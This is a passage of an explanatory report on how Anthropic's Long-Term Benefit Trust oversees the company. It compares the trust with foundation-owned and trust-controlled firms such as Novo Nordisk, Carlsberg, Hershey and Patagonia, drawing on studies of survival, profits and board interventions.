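It is hard to tell from the appointments how independently the trustees chose. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, on Hastings' leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. Hastings also said he was joining because he believed in Anthropic's approach. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, warmly welcomed both him and Narasimhan. They look like people management might have picked anyway, but the trustees and management could also have honestly agreed on them. Nobody has disclosed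 who first suggested them.

### Whether the trust has changed a decision

No public evidence shows that the LTBT has changed any decision at Anthropic apart from who sits on the board. It has never removed a director. When two of the original trustees left in January 2026, Anthropic quoted Shah crediting them with building the trust, and the only example he gave was "the work of appointing board members like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings".

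A few weeks later, in February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which weakened the company's commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The policy had included that commitment since 2023. The trustees' opinion would have been more interesting on this decision than on any other. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In thezvi's reading of the company's prospectus, Anthropic will likewise slow development only if the rest of the industry does too, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do.

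The policy required the company's board to consult the trustees before changing it, and the trust had chosen three of the six directors at the time. The trustees have not said publicly what they advised. They may have agreed that pausing alone would only let less careful companies take the lead, which is a respectable argument. They may have objected and been overruled, since they had no veto. Or they may have objected to an even weaker draft and got it changed.

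Outsiders cannot tell trustees who influence a company's plans from trustees who never ask a difficult question when neither leaves a record. Managers who expect the trustees to oppose a risky plan, for example, may drop it before anyone writes it down. Both sides also have reasons to keep a disagreement private. The company wants to reassure customers and investors, and trustees who embarrass it may find that managers tell them less afterward.

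The SSC's history shows that an overseeing body's silence doesn't necessarily mean inaction. The public learned only through Kolter's sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit that his committee had formally asked for two delays. No LTBT trustee has had to give a similar account. The trustees could settle much of the question of whether they have acted by publishing their advice on the February change, with any confidential details removed.

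The trust has been slow to make appointments and has an empty seat on the board, which is modest evidence that the trustees have been less active than their powers allow. Trustees who were working hard behind the scenes would presumably also want all their votes on the board.

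## What older trust-controlled and foundation-controlled companies show

Trusts and foundations controlled ordinary companies long before anyone set one up to oversee AI. Their history offers some evidence on whether overseers neglect a company when they have no personal claim on its profits, and on what happens when overseers and directors disagree.

### How Danish foundations hold control

Most of the evidence comes from Denmark. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business and usually has the task of preserving it. A founder gives it shares, often because no descendant is able or willing to take over, and can't take them back. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can demand dividends from it or sell it. Denmark has more than 1,300 such foundations, about 400 of which own economically significant companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations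 live forever*. The brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk all have foundation owners. American examples are rarer, partly because US tax law limits the stakes that private foundations can hold in businesses.

Foundations often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. At Novo Nordisk, an A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same face value, according to the company's *Notice convening Extraordinary General Meeting* (2025). The A shares make up 24% of the capital and carry 76% of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the capital and controls 77% of the votes through its investment company, Novo Holdings (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025). A simple majority elects directors, so the foundation can choose all of them except those elected by employees.

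A government agency, the Danish Business Authority, keeps a register of industrial foundations and supervises them. The LTBT has no comparable supervisor.

### Survival, profits and turnover of managers

In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 other limited companies a year from 2003 to 2012, leaving out financial firms and very small ones. The foundation-owned companies were much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38 for companies in general. The researchers therefore adjusted most results for size, industry and profitability, and made separate comparisons with large companies and with family firms.

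| Measure | Foundation-owned against all other companies | Foundation-owned against family firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% against 10%, unadjusted | Also higher, unadjusted |
| Risk of closing or merging | Lower after adjustment | No clear difference |
| Share of assets financed by owners' money instead of debt | 52% against 42% | 6 percentage points higher after adjustment |
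| Managers leaving each year | 0.07 fewer per company after adjustment | 0.03 fewer, but the evidence is weak |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 against 0.46 | 0.01 higher after adjustment |

Foundation-owned companies differ a lot from other companies in debt and survival, but very little in long-term behaviour. Family firms come close to them on several measures, which suggests that much of the effect comes from having a committed owner of any kind.

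Managers normally leave foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, but the difference disappears after a loss-making year. Foundation-owned companies then lose more managers than family firms do. Thomsen and colleagues suggest this is because owners who manage their own companies find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives. So foundation boards seem to react when a company is in trouble, even though their members don't personally lose money. But these boards were reacting to losses, whereas the LTBT may have to act in a year when Anthropic's results are excellent.

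The evidence on profits is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those with personal or dispersed owners. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, calls the model financially sustainable but adds that success depends on a climate of good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

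These results count against the standard economic worry that managers will waste money if no owner profits from watching them. The evidence that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others is stronger than the evidence that they do best. The 2018 study did not test whether long-term behaviour pays off financially.

Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. Their data covered 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). They argue that directors who keep their distance receive information and decisions much as outside owners would. This favours Anthropic's separate trustees over OpenAI's heavily overlapping boards, but only as a way of running a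 successful business, because Hansmann and Thomsen measured economic performance and a board can oversee profits well while overlooking a danger to the public.

### Whether selection explains the results

Selection probably explains part of the difference in survival. A founder typically hands over a company some 30 years after starting it, so a company that failed in its tenth year never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this and also look only at companies that had reached the age of 30. Of these, 30% of the foundation-owned companies and 80% of the others had gone by the age of 60. This comparison is fairer but still favors the foundation-owned companies, because a company whose founder gave it away in its 45th year must have survived until then.

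The survival measure also counts a merger as a failure. A foundation that exists to keep a company independent will turn down most offers for it. The company then survives by this measure, even if its shareholders and perhaps its workers would have done better under a new owner.

Founders may also choose a foundation because their company is already cautious and plans far ahead, in which case foundation ownership didn't cause those habits. Thomsen and colleagues think such selection is very likely and leave the question of cause to future research. They don't recommend making foundation ownership compulsory.

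The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project it funds on how foundations like itself contribute to business and society. The funding doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to want replications by people with no connection to the foundations.

### The attempted sale of Hershey

A foundation or trust that controls a company may also want to sell it. The American chocolate maker Hershey is controlled by a charitable trust that its founder, Milton Hershey, set up to support a boarding school for poor children. By 2002 the trust had more than half of its wealth in the company's shares. Trustees normally try to avoid such a concentration, which in this case meant that a fall in chocolate sales would badly hurt the school.

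In July 2002 the trustees who controlled Hershey announced that they planned to sell their controlling stake, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale, saying it would harm the local community. He persuaded a court to block it temporarily. The trustees soon abandoned the sale, and the price fell back to $65.00. Sitkoff and Klick (2008), who recount the episode in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

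The trustees had a respectable case for selling the company. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, a critical account from an organisation for donors, says that Hershey had considered selling it himself and wanted his wealth to serve the school's orphans first. It also reports the attorney general's argument that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. On that view, the attorney general could put the town's interests ahead of those of the children the trust was set up to help.

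The town did have something to lose. August Memmi, a local official quoted by Florida Trend, said that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey and that the community would lose its identity without the company. But preserving that identity wasn't the trust's purpose, so a powerful public enforcer was defending voters' interests against trustees who were arguably doing their job.

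OpenAI could face a similar problem, because a future attorney general of California might be more eager to protect jobs in San Francisco than to defend a delay that threatened them. The Hershey case shows that an attorney general can stop a controlling charity within weeks, but it involved a sale the trustees had announced in advance. An attorney general can't respond as easily to a private decision to let a risky release go ahead.

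Nobody could easily replace him as enforcer. When the school's alumni association later tried to challenge the trust, a court held that the association had no standing, according to Capital Research Center, a group that often criticises foundations. The court called the association's concern real and commendable but "not a substitute for an actual interest".

Sitkoff and Klick treat the $2.7 billion as a loss to society because they think the sale would have given the company better owners. But a share price leaves out most effects on outsiders. Anthropic's shares might fall after its trustees delayed a dangerous model, even if the delay was right. The $2.7 billion therefore doesn't show that trusts should avoid costly decisions.

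### Patagonia's split between votes and profits

The clothing company Patagonia adopted a structure closer to Anthropic's in September 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which carry no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit. The trust chooses the board and must approve changes to the charter. Holdfast receives the profits that Patagonia doesn't reinvest, which the company expected to be about $100 million a year.

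Patagonia's trustees, like Anthropic's, control votes but have no claim on profits. However, Patagonia's profits go to a nonprofit that broadly shares the trust's aims, while Anthropic's shareholders include investors who paid billions of dollars and expect a return. The Chouinards owned all of Patagonia, so they could create the structure without asking investors, and they still help guide the trust.

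Holdfast also doesn't remove the conflict between profit and purpose. If Patagonia stopped selling a popular jacket because making it polluted a river, Holdfast would have less to spend on protecting other rivers. Patagonia's arrangement is only four years old, so it offers little evidence of how trustees handle such a choice.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed how quickly a controlling owner can change a board. The foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy and was briefly Europe's most valuable company. By October the company's shares had fallen 56% in a year, as its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it.

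The Novo Nordisk Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. He thought the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market, according to *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025). The company had already appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, that summer. The board then offered to add a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive changes and didn't want to wait until the annual meeting in March (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025).

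On 21 October the board announced that the two sides could not agree. It called a special shareholder meeting and cited the foundation's majority of the votes as a reason, according to Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*. At the meeting on 14 November, chair Helge Lund and six other directors stepped down. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair along with three other new directors, as Novo Nordisk (2025) reported. Sørensen kept his post at the foundation.

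The foundation had said it wanted at least half of the directors elected by shareholders to be independent. But one independent nominee, Mikael Dolsten, a former chief scientist at Pfizer, did not join the board, so only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were independent. The other three held positions at the foundation or Novo Holdings.

Some other owners objected. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Novo Nordisk's third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason (The Financial Express, *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote*, 2025). It abstained again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026, this time over concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*, 2026). Mikael Bak, head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that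 the foundation should keep the company at arm's length. He wanted an independent chair within 18 months.

Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, also rejected Sørensen's approach, saying the dispute had confirmed that her foundation should do the opposite (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). Research on separation between foundations and managers partly supports her, but a foundation that keeps its distance may also be slow to notice a failing strategy. It is too early to say whether the new board is better than the old one.

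The foundation handled the change far better than OpenAI's board handled Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. It named most of the new directors on the day the dispute became public, explained what it thought had gone wrong, and supported the chief executive, so employees had no popular leader to follow out of the company. Its task was also easier, because many investors already wanted the company to do better and the foundation was promising to restore growth.

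### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

The Danish foundations usually want what is good for the business. A financially healthy Carlsberg serves the Carlsberg Foundation's purpose, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation intervened because Novo Nordisk was falling behind its competitors. None of these cases shows an owner forcing a thriving company to give up a profitable product to protect outsiders, which is what an AI company's overseers may have to do.

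The older owners also resemble the OpenAI Foundation more than the LTBT because they have a financial stake in their companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's 28% stake gives it a good reason to watch the company closely, and the OpenAI Foundation has a similar reason with its 26%. The LTBT's trustees have no stake, so they lack the motive that may have made foundation boards act after a loss. The older owners' attention to profits is therefore weak evidence that the LTBT's trustees will watch over safety.

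Speed is another difference. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needed 24 days from the public announcement to install its directors, after months of disagreement. An AI company could finish testing a model and release it in less time. The LTBT's trustees can formally replace a director much faster, but Sørensen already had a list of candidates and knew the company from 16 years as its chief executive.

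The older companies also depend less on outside money. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership doesn't suit every company, because it requires a business that can pay for much of its own growth. Anthropic relies on outside investors to help pay for its computing. Those investors can't vote out the trustees, but they can refuse to buy more shares. A company that must pay for new data centres every few months can't ignore that threat for years the way a Danish brewer with little debt can.

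The foundations' record weakens one argument against the LTBT, that a company will decline if the people who choose its directors don't share in its profits. Many foundation-owned companies have done well for decades. But they operated under a specialist supervisor in a country with little corruption, and most of their foundations owned shares, so they stood to lose money if the company did badly.

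Schultz told Kongskov that if Denmark's Carlsberg Foundation has "red lines", the company needs to understand them, and that the foundation should have the right advisers ready before a crisis. This advice applies directly to AI companies. Anthropic's trustees could tell the directors now which test results would lead them to demand a delay. Ten days before a release, they would already have argued about the principle and would only have to settle whether the model had produced those results.
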